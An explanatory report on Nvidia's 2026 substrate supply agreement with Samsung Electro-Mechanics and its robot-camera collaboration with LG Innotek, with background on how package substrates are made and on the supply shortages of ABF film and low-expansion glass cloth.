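# Nvidia's 2026 agreements with Samsung Electro-Mechanics and LG Innotek

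## The companies, the parts and the announcements

In October 2026, two South Korean makers of electronic components, Samsung Electro-Mechanics and LG Innotek, announced closer work with Nvidia, the American company whose processors run much of the world's AI. Samsung Electro-Mechanics has a contract to supply Nvidia over several years with package substrates, the layered boards that sit between a chip and the circuit board, and Nvidia will help pay for the production lines. LG Innotek and Nvidia have a technical collaboration. LG Innotek has built cameras and sensing units for robots around an Nvidia technology, but neither company has reported an order from Nvidia.

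Press coverage tended to combine the two agreements. Lee's (2026) *Nvidia broadens ties with Korean component makers* puts both under one headline, although it discusses them separately. Even readers who know the companies could confuse who sells what, because each also makes the other's product. LG Innotek has a semiconductor-substrate business, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics makes camera modules.

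### The sequence of announcements

LG Innotek went first, showing a set of sensing products on Tuesday 20 October in Berlin at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference. The set included 3-megapixel camera modules and a "multimodal vision system", which combines several cameras with other sensors such as radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The products use Holoscan Sensor Bridge, Nvidia's technology for sending sensor data over a network directly into the memory of an AI computer's graphics processor. In a press release two days later, LG Innotek (2026) presented the work as a step towards a leading position in "physical AI", the industry's name for AI that senses and acts in the world, as in robots and self-driving cars.

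That wording is ambitious, since so far there is only a demonstration and a plan. According to Lee, LG Innotek wants to extend the collaboration to vision systems and hands for humanoid robots, and the companies intend to show further products in 2027 at GTC and at CES, the electronics fair in Las Vegas. *엔비디아, 삼성전기 기판에 공동투자…LG이노텍과 '로봇 눈' 개발* (권, 2026) quotes an LG Innotek official who expects more contact with the physical-AI companies that use Nvidia's platforms, and more chances to supply them. This suggests that any buyers would probably be robot makers, not Nvidia, and that Nvidia's role would be to make LG Innotek's cameras easier for them to adopt.

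At the same conference, on 21 October, Nvidia announced that it would expand manufacturing capacity with six suppliers, including Samsung Electro-Mechanics. *英伟达携手六大供应链伙伴扩产* (杨, 2026), in the Chinese technology press, lists the others as Amkor of the United States, Ibiden of Japan, and the Taiwanese companies King Yuan Electronics (KYEC), Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL) and Unimicron. Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Ibiden and Unimicron are the three substrate makers, and Nvidia wants its agreements with them to bring the substrate capacity for its products to 2.5 times the current level within three years. Samsung Electro-Mechanics made its own announcement the same day. *삼성전기, 엔비디아와 생산능력 확충···AI 기판 새 거점 세운다* (이, 2026) reported that evening on the company's plan for dedicated lines in the cities of Sejong and Busan.

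Samsung Electro-Mechanics was probably already supplying substrates to Nvidia before the October contract, although 杨 describes it as a newcomer to Nvidia's substrate supply chain. 권 notes that Nvidia had never before named the company as an official substrate supplier, but that the industry already understood it to be making substrates for one of Nvidia's processors, the Groq 3 language processing unit. Wang's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics poised to enter Nvidia NVSwitch substrate supply chain* reported a first role supplying substrates for NVSwitch, the switch that links Nvidia's processors to one another. The October contract therefore seems to have made an existing relationship public, and to have made it larger and longer-term.

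The agreement changed within a month. On 17 November, Nvidia (2026) announced another round of commitments with suppliers, including an amendment meant to help Samsung Electro-Mechanics' existing factories produce more. Samsung Electro-Mechanics gave a wider account on 18 November, Korean time. *Samsung Electro-Mechanics expands substrate, MLCC supply to Nvidia* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company also mentioned possible further funding from Nvidia and adding multilayer ceramic capacitors, small parts that steady a chip's supply voltage, to the agreement. LG Innotek was not part of the November announcement.

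### Samsung Electro-Mechanics and LG Innotek

Samsung Electro-Mechanics belongs to the Samsung group, but it is a separate listed company from Samsung Electronics, the maker of phones and memory chips. Samsung Electronics is its largest shareholder, with a little under a quarter of the shares, and has long been one of its main customers. Samsung Electronics also has its own, much older business with Nvidia, but it is not the supplier in the substrate contract. Samsung Electro-Mechanics had sales of about 10 trillion won in 2024, from capacitors, package substrates and camera modules. It is already a leading supplier of capacitors for AI servers, with an estimated 40 percent of the market, according to Nam.

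Samsung Electro-Mechanics' substrate factories were close to full before the Nvidia contract. In the first half of 2026, 권 reports, the company had capacity for 366,000 square metres of package substrate and made 325,000, or 89 percent of capacity, up from 70 percent in 2025. In September, a month before the Nvidia announcement, it announced plans to spend 6.78 trillion won (roughly $5 billion) on more capacity in Sejong and Vietnam for the type of substrate that large processors use. That is about two thirds of a year's sales at the 2024 level, which helps explain why a supplier in this position might want a customer to share the cost.

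Nvidia is also far from its only customer for substrates. On 19 October, two days before the Nvidia announcement, the company disclosed a 360.5 billion won ($271 million) contract for substrates that go under memory chips, as Jo (2026), in *Samsung Electro-Mechanics wins W360.5b memory substrate supply deal*, reported. The company did not name the buyer. Evertiq's *Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics co-invest in ABF substrate capacity* (2026) places both contracts in a broader move towards long-term deals, which the company says make it less exposed to the industry's booms and slumps. (ABF, in that title, is the insulating film between the fine wiring layers of high-end substrates.)

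LG Innotek is the larger of the two by sales, at about 21 trillion won in 2024, but it depends far more on a single customer, Apple. Most of its revenue comes from smartphone camera modules. It also makes sensors for cars, communication modules and semiconductor substrates. The company is part of LG Group, and LG Electronics, the group's appliance and television maker, owns about two fifths of its shares.

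Robots are a recent addition to LG Innotek's business. In May 2025 it began developing vision systems with Boston Dynamics, the American robot maker that belongs to Hyundai Motor Group. 권 reports that LG Innotek's plant in Paju, north of Seoul, began mass-producing camera modules for a robotics customer in North America in July 2026. LG Innotek therefore had robotics customers before it showed anything in Berlin, and the work with Nvidia adds a new way to connect its cameras to a robot's computer.

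### From wafer to server

Nvidia designs chips but owns no factories that make them. It buys each manufacturing step from other companies, so a processor passes through several of them before it reaches a data centre. The substrate added along the way can come from Sejong or Busan.

Production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon about 30 centimetres across. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC builds billions of transistors and their wiring on it in layers, and the wafer is then cut into separate chips, or dies. For Vera Rubin NVL72, the rack-scale AI system that Nvidia first shipped in volume in the third quarter of 2026, TSMC uses its 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes. These names identify generations of manufacturing technology more than the size of anything on the chip.

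A processor die needs fast memory beside it to be of much use for AI. Memory makers supply this as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of memory dies. Advanced packaging is the step that joins the processor and the HBM into one closely connected unit.

The interposer makes this possible. It is a thin layer, often of silicon, with very fine wiring, and the processor and memory sit side by side on it. Data can cross between them over thousands of short connections, far more than an ordinary circuit board has room for.

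TSMC calls its version of the process CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". The chips go onto a wafer of interposers, and each finished unit then goes onto a substrate. Amkor and SPIL, two packaging specialists, do some of this work and are adding capacity for Nvidia. SPIL's new lines in Taiwan cover "bumping" (adding the tiny metal contacts through which chips connect), interposer wafer production, assembly and testing. Advanced packaging has been one of the bottlenecks in AI hardware. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*, called it a key one when Nvidia agreed in July to help finance Amkor's expansion in Arizona.

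The next part is the package substrate, the layered board between a chip and the circuit board. It carries power up to the chip and signals in both directions. The contacts under an interposer are too small and too close together to connect directly to a circuit board, so the wiring inside the substrate fans out to match the board's wider spacing. Large processors use a type called a flip-chip ball grid array, or FC-BGA, in which the chips face down onto the substrate and a grid of solder balls underneath joins the substrate to the circuit board.

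The interposer and the substrate are both flat pieces of wiring underneath a chip, but the interposer mainly connects chips to each other inside the package, while the substrate connects the package to the outside. Samsung Electro-Mechanics' contract with Nvidia is for substrates. They will go under the processors that do the computing and the switch chips that pass data between processors at high speed.

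A multilayer ceramic capacitor, or MLCC, is a small block of alternating ceramic and metal layers that stores electric charge. When a processor suddenly draws more current, nearby MLCCs keep the voltage steady by releasing charge faster than the main power supply can react. Many sit on the circuit board or on the package close to the chip, but Evertiq reports that manufacturers increasingly embed them in the substrate. This helps explain why a company that makes both MLCCs and substrates would want to sell them together.

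Chips are tested more than once because a fault becomes more expensive the later it is found. A bad die caught on the wafer wastes only that die, but the same fault in a finished package can waste a processor, several stacks of memory, an interposer and a substrate. KYEC, one of the companies that test for Nvidia, is building new test facilities in the United States with Nvidia's financial help. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn then mount the chips on circuit boards and fit the boards into servers and racks with power, cooling and network connections.

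Each of these steps can hold up the rest. If substrates run short, finished dies and memory stacks sit in storage, no matter how many wafers TSMC can process. Nvidia has responded in 2026 by spending ahead of need. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, finds that the company is reserving capacity at nearly every stage, and the contract with Samsung Electro-Mechanics is part of that effort.

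LG Innotek hopes to sell camera modules that would work alongside Nvidia's hardware in other companies' robots, so its products do not take this route. A camera module is a finished unit of lens, image sensor and electronics, ready to go into a device such as a phone, a car or a robot. The lens focuses light on the sensor, which turns it into electrical signals, and the electronics pass these on as data. Besides computers for data centres, Nvidia sells computers for robots, including Jetson Thor, a model for humanoids. A robot maker that buys such a computer has to connect cameras to it.

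### Nvidia's other business in South Korea

Both deals are small additions to an existing trade between Nvidia and South Korea. Nvidia buys memory from the country's two big memory makers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix. Samsung Electronics' memory chips went into Nvidia's first graphics card in 1995, and Nvidia (2025) described the company as a key supplier of HBM3E and HBM4, two recent generations of high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Nvidia are developing the next generation of memory together. Nvidia also sells processors to South Korea. At the end of October 2025, around the APEC summit in Gyeongju, it set out a plan to supply the country with more than 250,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the processors that do most AI computing), according to Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia to Supply Over 250,000 GPUs to Korea* (2025). Samsung Electronics alone planned a system with more than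 50,000, to help run its chip factories and to develop robots. LG Group followed in June 2026 with plans for an "AI factory", Nvidia's term for a data centre that trains and runs AI. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA and LG Group Build an AI Factory to Advance Physical AI*, lists robotics and autonomous driving among its uses, so LG Innotek's parent group was already an Nvidia partner in robotics four months before the display in Berlin.

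## How a package substrate works and why it is hard to make

The wiring in a package substrate connects contacts on the upper side to solder balls on the lower side, which are much farther apart. The contacts can be as little as 90 micrometres (µm) apart, slightly less than the thickness of a sheet of office paper, while the solder balls are usually about a millimetre apart. At those spacings, a square millimetre has room for more than 120 contacts on top and about one solder ball underneath. Many of the upper contacts share the same supply voltage or the same ground, so the substrate can join them through wide sheets of copper. But each signal needs its own path, and the wires have to spread outwards and downwards through several layers before they have enough room.

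A processor with more signals therefore needs more layers, and usually a larger substrate. Samsung Electro-Mechanics' *High-Density Package Substrates for High-Integration Semiconductors*, a product page, lists a size of about 110 by 110 mm and 26 layers of wiring as requirements for high-performance computing. The wires on the company's mass-produced substrates are as narrow as 9 µm, with gaps of 12 µm between them. The page lists designs with up to 20 layers in mass production and 22 layers in samples, so the company was probably not making 26-layer substrates in volume when it wrote the page. These figures cover a product range, and the substrate under a particular Nvidia chip may be smaller.

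An ordinary server processor has no stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it and needs less space. AMD's Epyc 9004 processors, released in 2022, have a package of about 72 by 75 mm, a little under half the area of the largest size Samsung Electro-Mechanics gives.

### Building up the layers

Manufacturers start an FC-BGA substrate with its middle layer, the core, which is a stiff board made from copper-clad laminate. AGC, a Japanese glass and chemicals company that makes the laminate, describes it in its *Semiconductor-related Business Briefing* (2026) as glass cloth soaked in resin, with copper foil on both sides. Samsung Electro-Mechanics' standard cores are 0.4 to 1.2 mm thick, and the designs with the most layers use the thicker ones.

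A mechanical drill makes holes, typically 0.1 to 0.3 mm wide, through the core. The factory plates the hole walls with copper to carry current between the two faces, fills the remaining space, and etches a first pattern of wiring on each face. The core can make up half of the finished substrate's thickness, but its wiring is coarse, and most of the signal routing is in the layers above and below it.

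Those layers use ABF film, which comes in sheets a few hundredths of a millimetre thick. A machine presses a sheet onto each face of the core under vacuum, which prevents air bubbles, and heat then hardens it. The film contains no glass cloth, so a laser can cut small, clean holes in it, and its surface is smooth enough for fine wiring. The laser drills down to the copper underneath, and each hole becomes a via, a vertical connection between two layers.

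Manufacturers next coat the film and the inside of the holes with a very thin "seed" layer of copper, then form the wires. A patent application that Kung and Ho filed for the Taiwanese chip designer Via Technologies in 2002 describes the same sequence: film on both sides, laser drilling, a copper seed layer, circuit patterns and contact pads. The basic method is more than twenty years old, but substrates now have to be larger, with finer wires and more layers.

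Factories form the wires in two main ways. In the older, subtractive method, the factory starts with a full sheet of copper, covers the parts it wants to keep and dissolves the rest with a chemical. The chemical works sideways as well as downwards, so it thins the wires and may dissolve very narrow ones completely. The semi-additive method avoids most of this problem. The factory covers the seed layer with a light-sensitive film, opens narrow channels in the film where the wires should go, and grows copper inside the channels. It then strips off the film and etches the surface just long enough to remove the thin seed layer between the wires.

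On circuit boards, subtractive etching can make wires and gaps as narrow as 40 µm, and a modified semi-additive process can reach 30 µm, according to a poster by AT&S, an Austrian maker of circuit boards and substrates. The poster gives a figure of about 10 µm for substrates, which requires a still finer version of the semi-additive method.

The factory then presses on another sheet of film and repeats the cycle. If a 26-layer substrate has two layers of wiring on its core, it has twelve more on each side, and the panel goes through the cycle twelve times. Each new layer has to line up with the vias below it. Cameras check the pattern after each cycle because a broken wire in the third layer can't be reached once nine more layers cover it.

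The last layer is a protective coating with openings over the contact pads. The factory adds small solder bumps on the upper side, where the chip or interposer will sit, and cuts the panel into individual substrates. It runs electrical tests for breaks and short circuits and uses optical instruments to check that each piece is flat. The larger solder balls on the lower side usually go on after a packaging company has attached the chips. Some designs have capacitors inside the substrate, which adds steps.

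### Signal loss, warpage and flatness

Samsung Electro-Mechanics says the technical barriers to high-end AI substrates are exceptionally high. According to Evertiq, keeping signal loss low, controlling warpage, and making the surface flat all become harder as substrates get larger and more complex.

A signal loses strength for several reasons as it crosses a substrate. Narrow wires have more resistance than wide ones. Fast signals also travel mainly along the surface of the copper (at 10 gigahertz, within about 0.7 µm of it), so a rough surface increases the loss. AT&S gives a copper roughness of 4 µm for subtractive etching and between 1.1 and 2 µm for its semi-additive process. Perfectly smooth copper would reduce this loss, but the film would not stick to it as well. The insulation also absorbs some of the signal's energy, and any change in the width of a wire reflects part of the signal.

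Evertiq describes very fine patterning as a way to limit signal loss. Even if thin wires lose more, the patterning probably helps because it produces wires with straight edges and even widths, which reflect less of the signal, and because finer wiring lets more signals take short, direct paths.

Warpage is bending that occurs because the materials in a package expand by different amounts when heated. For each degree Celsius of warming, silicon expands by about 3 parts in a million and copper by about 17. Hardened build-up film generally expands more than copper, and glass fibre much less. Solder joins these materials while they are hot, setting at a little over 200 °C. Each material then shrinks by a different amount as the package cools to room temperature.

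Over a distance of 25 mm from the centre of a package, cooling by 200 degrees would shrink silicon by about 15 µm and copper by about 85 µm. Where contacts are 90 µm apart, that 70 µm difference is most of the distance between them. A real substrate shrinks less than pure copper because the glass cloth in its core restrains it, but the mismatch still strains solder joints near the edge. Because the silicon is only on the upper side, the package also tends to bend as its temperature changes, like a strip of two different metals.

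Building the film layers on both sides of the core at once keeps the substrate itself roughly in balance, but never perfectly, because the copper pattern differs from layer to layer. For a given curvature, the height of the bow increases with the square of the width, so a 100 mm substrate bows four times as much as a 50 mm one. A thicker core resists bending but lengthens the path for power and signals.

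Even a substrate that isn't bowed can have an uneven surface. Film over a dense group of wires tends to end up slightly higher than film over an empty area, and the difference carries into the next layer. After several layers, the surface may be too uneven for the optical equipment to print fine lines sharply. At the end, thousands of solder bumps have to touch their contacts at once, and a few that sit too low leave open connections. According to Evertiq, warpage and flatness affect both yield, the share of finished parts that are good, and long-term reliability. A joint that passes its first test can still crack after many cycles of heating and cooling.

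### Why larger substrates yield fewer good parts

Factories make substrates on large rectangular panels, commonly 510 by 515 mm. The following example uses an invented defect rate.

One panel holds 100 substrates of 50 by 50 mm or 25 substrates of 100 by 100 mm. Suppose that defects fall at random across the panel, that a single defect ruins a substrate, and that 90 percent of the small substrates turn out good. A large substrate covers the area of four small ones, and all four areas have to be free of defects, so about 66 percent of the large substrates (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) would turn out good.

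| | 50 mm substrates | 100 mm substrates |
|---|---|---|
| Substrates per panel | 100 | 25 |
| Share that are good | 90% | about 66% |
| Good substrates per panel | 90 | about 16 |

With the same panel, equipment and number of defects, the factory now has 16 parts to sell instead of 90. The larger size alone would have cut the number to a quarter, and the defects cut it further, to less than a fifth.

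Real factories can do better or worse than this model predicts. Defects often cluster, such as around a scratch, and several defects in one place ruin only one large substrate, so the yield of large substrates can be higher than 66 percent. But the model leaves out warpage and misalignment, which get worse with size. It also leaves out the space needed between substrates for cutting, which could reduce the number of large substrates from 25 to 16.

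The model also uses the same number of layers for both sizes, but AI substrates tend to have more. If each build-up cycle succeeds 99 percent of the time, a substrate with four cycles has a 96 percent chance of being made without a failure, and one with twelve has an 89 percent chance. The extra cycles also take more machine time, so a production line finishes fewer panels in a month.

All this makes capacity figures hard to interpret. Substrate makers often state capacity in square metres, and a factory can process the same area as before while shipping far fewer substrates. If Nvidia's target of 2.5 times the current capacity refers to area, and its packages keep getting larger, the new capacity will support less than 2.5 times as many finished processors.

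### The supply of ABF film

News stories about an "ABF shortage" can refer to the film or to the finished substrates that contain it. The substrates are clearly scarce. In July, Wang reported that the shortage would probably last for years (*AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage*, 2026). By August, according to Wang, Nvidia, AMD and the largest cloud companies were reserving capacity through 2028 and pressing suppliers to plan for 2029 and 2030 (*AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills*, 2026). Wang expected high-end capacity to fall short in 2026 and the gap to widen in the following two years (*AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints*, 2026).

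There is much weaker evidence of a shortage of the film, even though one company makes nearly all of it. Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company best known for its seasonings, launched ABF in 1999 and has more than 95 percent of the world market, according to TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026). In the year to March 2026, Ajinomoto's electronic materials, mostly ABF, earned 54.6 billion yen in operating profit on sales of 100.7 billion yen, accounting for 30 percent of the company's operating profit and 6 percent of its sales.

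Ajinomoto's chief executive, Shigeo Nakamura, helped develop the film in the 1990s. Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material* reports that in June 2026 he expected the company to be able to meet demand until 2030, with more uncertainty after that. The company thinks the real bottleneck may be the capacity to make substrates. Ajinomoto has almost the whole market, which gives it a reason to reassure customers, since doubts about supply would encourage them to look for alternatives. Nakamura gave a similar reason for limiting price increases, warning that large ones could push others to develop technologies that avoid ABF.

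Some evidence supports the company's confidence. Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026) notes that Ajinomoto could make more film with its existing equipment by moving from one shift to several. A plant in Gunma prefecture also began operating in 2025, and the company plans to expand it in phases through 2030.

The company's longer-term plans look modest compared with those of substrate makers. TrendForce (2025) reported that the company would invest at least 25 billion yen to increase ABF capacity by 50 percent by 2030. It would then build a factory in Gifu prefecture, starting construction in 2028 and production in 2032, although Nakamura has said it could bring the date forward. Demand for film will probably grow faster than the number of chips, because larger substrates with more layers use more film. Nvidia is only one buyer, so total demand for film may not rise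 in line with its substrate target, but extra shifts may have to cover much of the difference between demand and planned capacity.

Ajinomoto would be hard to replace quickly. It develops each version of ABF with a particular customer, so a rival has to match a specific recipe and then pass that customer's tests. China has the most pressing reason to try. In August, *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* (James, 2026) covered reports that Ajinomoto had told customers in mainland China to expect less film. Chinese producers meet less than 5 percent of the country's needs. The reported cut came after Beijing restricted rare earth exports, so it may have more to do with the trade dispute than with a film shortage.

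### The shortage of low-expansion glass cloth

The glass cloth in the core is in much shorter supply. Ordinary glass fibre expands less than copper or resin, but large packages need a special kind that expands about as little as silicon. The best known is T-glass, from the Japanese company Nittobo (Nitto Boseki). TrendForce says it keeps substrates' dimensions stable and reduces warpage, which makes it more important as packages grow.

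Nittobo and Taiwan Glass, the two largest suppliers of high-end glass cloth, were both short of capacity by June. Wang (2026), in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*, put low-expansion cloth among the scarcest types, along with a cloth that reduces signal loss in high-speed circuit boards. AI hardware is driving demand for both.

According to TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B* (2026), an executive at a circuit-board maker told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had booked most of Nittobo's premium cloth for the year. Apple reportedly sent executives to Japan to negotiate for a share. So a substrate maker with a new factory and a signed contract could still have to wait for cloth unless its customer has reserved some for it.

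In August 2026, Nittobo expected to triple its T-glass capacity from the year that ended in March 2026 to the year ending March 2029. Its president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said that "even this expansion will not be enough". *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026) reports that in November the company added 20 billion yen (about $127 million) of investment and raised its goal to 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029. If fiscal 2029 ends in March 2030, as is usual in Japan, the revised plan extends the expansion by a year and raises the target by about a fifth, but it may do little for the shortage in 2027 and 2028. Some capacity should arrive sooner, since Nittobo wants to double its output in Taiwan from the 2025 level by March 2028.

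Other companies can't easily fill the gap. DIGITIMES' *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求* (2026) lists the obstacles: a special glass recipe, melting the glass and drawing it into fine thread, weaving very thin cloth, and getting customers' approval. The Taiwanese companies Taiwan Glass, Nan Ya and Fulltech are building up a second source of supply. Their new lines will add usable capacity only after they reach acceptable yields and pass customers' tests, so deliveries are likely to lag well behind announcements of new production.

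Another approach is to reduce the need for the scarce cloth. Advanced Chip and Circuit Materials, an American company, is expanding a factory in La Crosse, Wisconsin, for insulating materials that use neither T-glass nor quartz fabric, according to Evertiq's *ACCM expands US capacity for AI substrate materials that don’t rely* (2026). AGC is developing a low-loss resin that could let makers of fast circuit boards get the performance they need from cloth one grade lower. Because the resin isn't for cores that have to resist warpage, it would ease the T-glass shortage only indirectly, if at all.

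### Glass cores as a possible successor

Several companies want to replace the core of resin and glass cloth with a solid sheet of glass. Glass is stiffer, changes shape less when heated, and has a very smooth surface. AGC, which is developing glass cores, expects them to spread fairly quickly in high-performance chips once the industry can make them properly. Glass cores could also ease the shortage of low-expansion cloth, because they contain no woven fibre.

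Glass would replace only the substrate's core, so the fine wiring above and below it would still need ABF as insulation. Analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, cited by Digital Today, expects that even if glass enters chip packages by 2028, manufacturers will probably use it with ABF. A prototype from the Japanese substrate maker Shinko combines the two, with eleven layers of copper wiring on each side of the glass.

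The main difficulty is that glass cracks. A core needs many thousands of holes from one face to the other, and making them can leave tiny cracks. The copper that fills the holes expands more than the glass around it, so heating can make a crack grow. Cutting the panel apart also leaves weak edges. Shinko's prototype has resin at its edges to reduce splitting and peeling under heat. *LG Innotek tackles glass substrate microcrack issue* (Wang, 2026) calls microcracks one of the technology's toughest yield challenges, and LG Innotek is applying its own AI to them.

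Samsung Electro-Mechanics has been among the more ambitious companies in this field, and it has had problems. On 2 July 2026 it signed a final agreement with Dongwoo Fine-Chem, the Korean subsidiary of Sumitomo Chemical, for a joint venture to make glass cores, according to Wang's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Sumitomo Chemical to form glass-core venture for chip substrates*. At the start of August, the company was still aiming for production in 2027, according to Hsiao's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics deepens AI supply-chain bet with new contracts* (2026).

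Two weeks later, 李's *三星电机玻璃基板量产时间表三度推迟，最早2028年才能投产* cited a report by the Korean trade publication The Elec that a prototype had failed a reliability test at a large maker of communications chips. The venture, GlaSSEM, has to redesign the part and submit it again. Its schedule had already slipped several times, and production may now start in 2028 or later. The report relies on unnamed sources, but it gives a specific cause for the delay, which makes it more credible than the earlier target. The first substrates Samsung Electro-Mechanics delivers under its Nvidia contract will almost certainly have conventional cores.

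Its competitors aren't far ahead. Absolics, the American glass-substrate subsidiary of South Korea's SKC, was in final qualification in August, but the industry's first product "keeps slipping", according to Tom's Hardware's *Glass substrate roadmaps examined*. Japan's DNP started a pilot line in December 2025 and aims for mass production in 2028. LG Innotek expects to begin supplying glass substrates at around the same time (Chiang, 2026, *LG Innotek targets 2028 glass substrate supply as it expands beyond smartphones*). AGC has pushed back its forecast and now expects customers to start on a small scale around 2028 and volumes to rise sharply around 2029, if the industry has solved the technical problems by then.

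## The substrate agreement of October 2026

Samsung Electro-Mechanics' agreement with Nvidia runs for several years from 2026 and covers substrates for Nvidia's next-generation computing chips and its network switches. New production lines in the South Korean cities of Sejong and Busan will supply only Nvidia, which will pay part of their cost.

Both companies announced the agreement on 21 October. Samsung Electro-Mechanics emphasized the new lines and growth. 김 (2026), in *삼성전기, 엔비디아 전용 AI 반도체 기판 생산라인 구축…전략적 파트너십 체결*, reports that the company expects the volume it supplies to Nvidia to rise by a double-digit percentage or more a year, on average, for several years. According to 杨, Nvidia's announcement also covered supply from existing factories.

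Both companies forecast that by 2028, Nvidia will take a "significant" share of Samsung Electro-Mechanics' total package substrate capacity. A supplier has an obvious reason to tell its shareholders this, so the forecast is more credible because Nvidia made it too.

### What the companies have not disclosed

Much of the contract remains private.

| Term | Announced | Not announced |
|---|---|---|
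| Products | Substrates for computing chips and network switches | Which chips, and the size and layer count of the substrates |
| Duration | Several years from 2026 | End date |
| Sites | Dedicated lines in Sejong and Busan | Capacity of each line |
| Funding | Both companies contribute | Total, each company's share, and the form of Nvidia's payment |
| Volume | Average growth of at least 10 percent a year | Starting volume |
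| Share of capacity | "Significant" by 2028 | Percentage |
| Price | Nothing | Prices, and any minimum purchase |

The growth forecast gives no upper limit or starting point. Deliveries in 2028 would be 21 percent higher than in 2026 if they grew 10 percent a year, and more than twice as high if they grew 50 percent a year. Nvidia wants its substrate suppliers to raise their combined capacity to 2.5 times the current level in three years, or by about 36 percent a year. Samsung Electro-Mechanics would have to grow about that fast to keep its present share.

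The forecast for 2028 narrows this down a little. Suppose, as an invented example, that Nvidia takes 5 percent of the company's capacity in 2026. If its orders grow by 10 percent a year and total capacity stays the same, Nvidia will take about 6 percent in 2028, which few people would call significant. To reach 20 percent, its orders would have to double every year. So either Nvidia is already a large customer, or the company expects growth well above the minimum it has announced.

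The form of Nvidia's payment is also unclear. Evertiq writes that the two companies will "jointly invest". According to Edaily's *삼성전기, 엔비디아와 AI 반도체 기판 동맹 강화…세종·부산에 전용 공장* (2026), Nvidia will put money directly into expanding the Korean plants. In November, 권's *삼성전기·엔비디아, GPU용 기판 협력 확대…추가 자금 지원 검토* (2026) described the October deal as an agreement on large-scale financial support.

These words could refer to different arrangements. If Nvidia is paying in advance for substrates, Samsung Electro-Mechanics must deliver them to earn the money. If Nvidia is buying machines, it may own part of the production line. Nvidia's agreements with Ibiden and Unimicron reserve capacity, and a similar arrangement would make sense here, but neither Nvidia nor Samsung Electro-Mechanics has described the Korean deal that way.

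The companies also haven't explained who has to obtain the low-expansion glass cloth for these substrates, or who pays if its price rises. Nvidia has reportedly reserved some of Nittobo's cloth, so it could help its supplier with materials as well as money.

When Samsung Electro-Mechanics disclosed a memory-substrate contract two days earlier, it did the opposite, publishing the value but not the customer's name. This may be because the memory contract is simpler. It covers supply throughout 2027, according to Evertiq's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics signs KRW 360.5bn memory substrate supply deal* (2026). The Nvidia agreement runs for several years and may leave prices and quantities to later orders.

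### The reported 3.7 trillion won and Tesla's role

On 22 October, the Maeil Business Newspaper, a South Korean daily, put the investment at 3.7 trillion won ($2.8 billion). It attributed the figure to industry sources, not to either company. According to a Reuters summary in KSL's *Samsung Electro-Mechanics gets $2.8 billion chip investment from Tesla, Nvidia, report says* (2026), Nvidia would contribute 2.6 trillion won and Tesla, the American carmaker, 1.1 trillion won. The money would pay for production lines in Sejong, which would supply substrates under a long-term contract.

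Other outlets repeated the story, but this adds no independent evidence. For example, EconoTimes' *Samsung and NVIDIA Expand South Korean Substrate Output for AI Chips* (2026) took the figure from the broadcaster CNA, which had taken it from the same newspaper. EconoTimes also notes that the companies have not confirmed the amount or Tesla's involvement.

The newspaper report and the official announcements both describe a long-term contract in which Nvidia helps pay for production lines. But the report, as relayed by Reuters and CNA, mentions only Sejong, while the companies listed sites in both Sejong and Busan. The 3.7 trillion won could cover the whole project or just one site. Accounts of the two companies' announcements do not mention Tesla.

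Tesla may still plausibly be involved. It designs its own AI processors for cars and robots, and Samsung Electronics has a contract to make some of them, so Tesla needs large substrates. If Tesla is paying for lines in Sejong, it probably has a separate agreement with Samsung Electro-Mechanics, since the lines in the Nvidia agreement are for Nvidia alone. The newspaper may have added together two deals at the same factory site.

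The size of Nvidia's reported contribution is also plausible. At 2.6 trillion won, or nearly $2 billion, it would equal about a quarter of Samsung Electro-Mechanics' 2024 sales. That is a large sum for the supplier, but Nvidia has announced payments of similar magnitude to other companies in its supply chain. In the same October announcement, Nvidia gave a figure for the test company KYEC and a rough one for Ibiden, but none for Samsung Electro-Mechanics. Nvidia may not have settled the amount by then, or Samsung Electro-Mechanics may have wanted to keep it private.

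The figure seems credible but is unconfirmed. Its precise split between two named investors suggests that the unnamed source knew about the negotiations, but the number could still be wrong or out of date. 권's account in November, when the companies were discussing further money, gives no total for the October funding.

### Samsung Electro-Mechanics' earlier work for Nvidia

Neither company had acknowledged the relationship before the October announcement made it official, 권 notes. The earlier substrates were reportedly for the Groq 3 language processing unit and may have been simpler than those under Nvidia's largest processors.

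A language processing unit runs language models that are already trained. Earlier generations of the design, which came from the start-up Groq, kept data in memory on the processor and had no stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it, and a chip like that can use a simpler package. Supplying its substrate would be only limited evidence that a company could make substrates for Nvidia's largest graphics processors, because those substrates have to carry an interposer and several memory stacks.

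The October terms refer to "compute chipsets", which could mean either kind of processor. The November announcement was more specific. Nam reports that the revised agreement increases the supply of substrates for next-generation graphics processing units, which suggests that these substrates were already part of the relationship.

张 calls Samsung Electro-Mechanics a new member of Nvidia's supply system in *英伟达与供应链伙伴扩大产能，未来三年基板产能计划提升至2.5倍*, as does 杨. Nvidia may have been referring only to its group of long-term substrate partners, or the earlier substrates may have reached Nvidia indirectly, through a company that packaged the chips. Either way, Nvidia is now planning its production around Samsung Electro-Mechanics and helping to pay for its factories.

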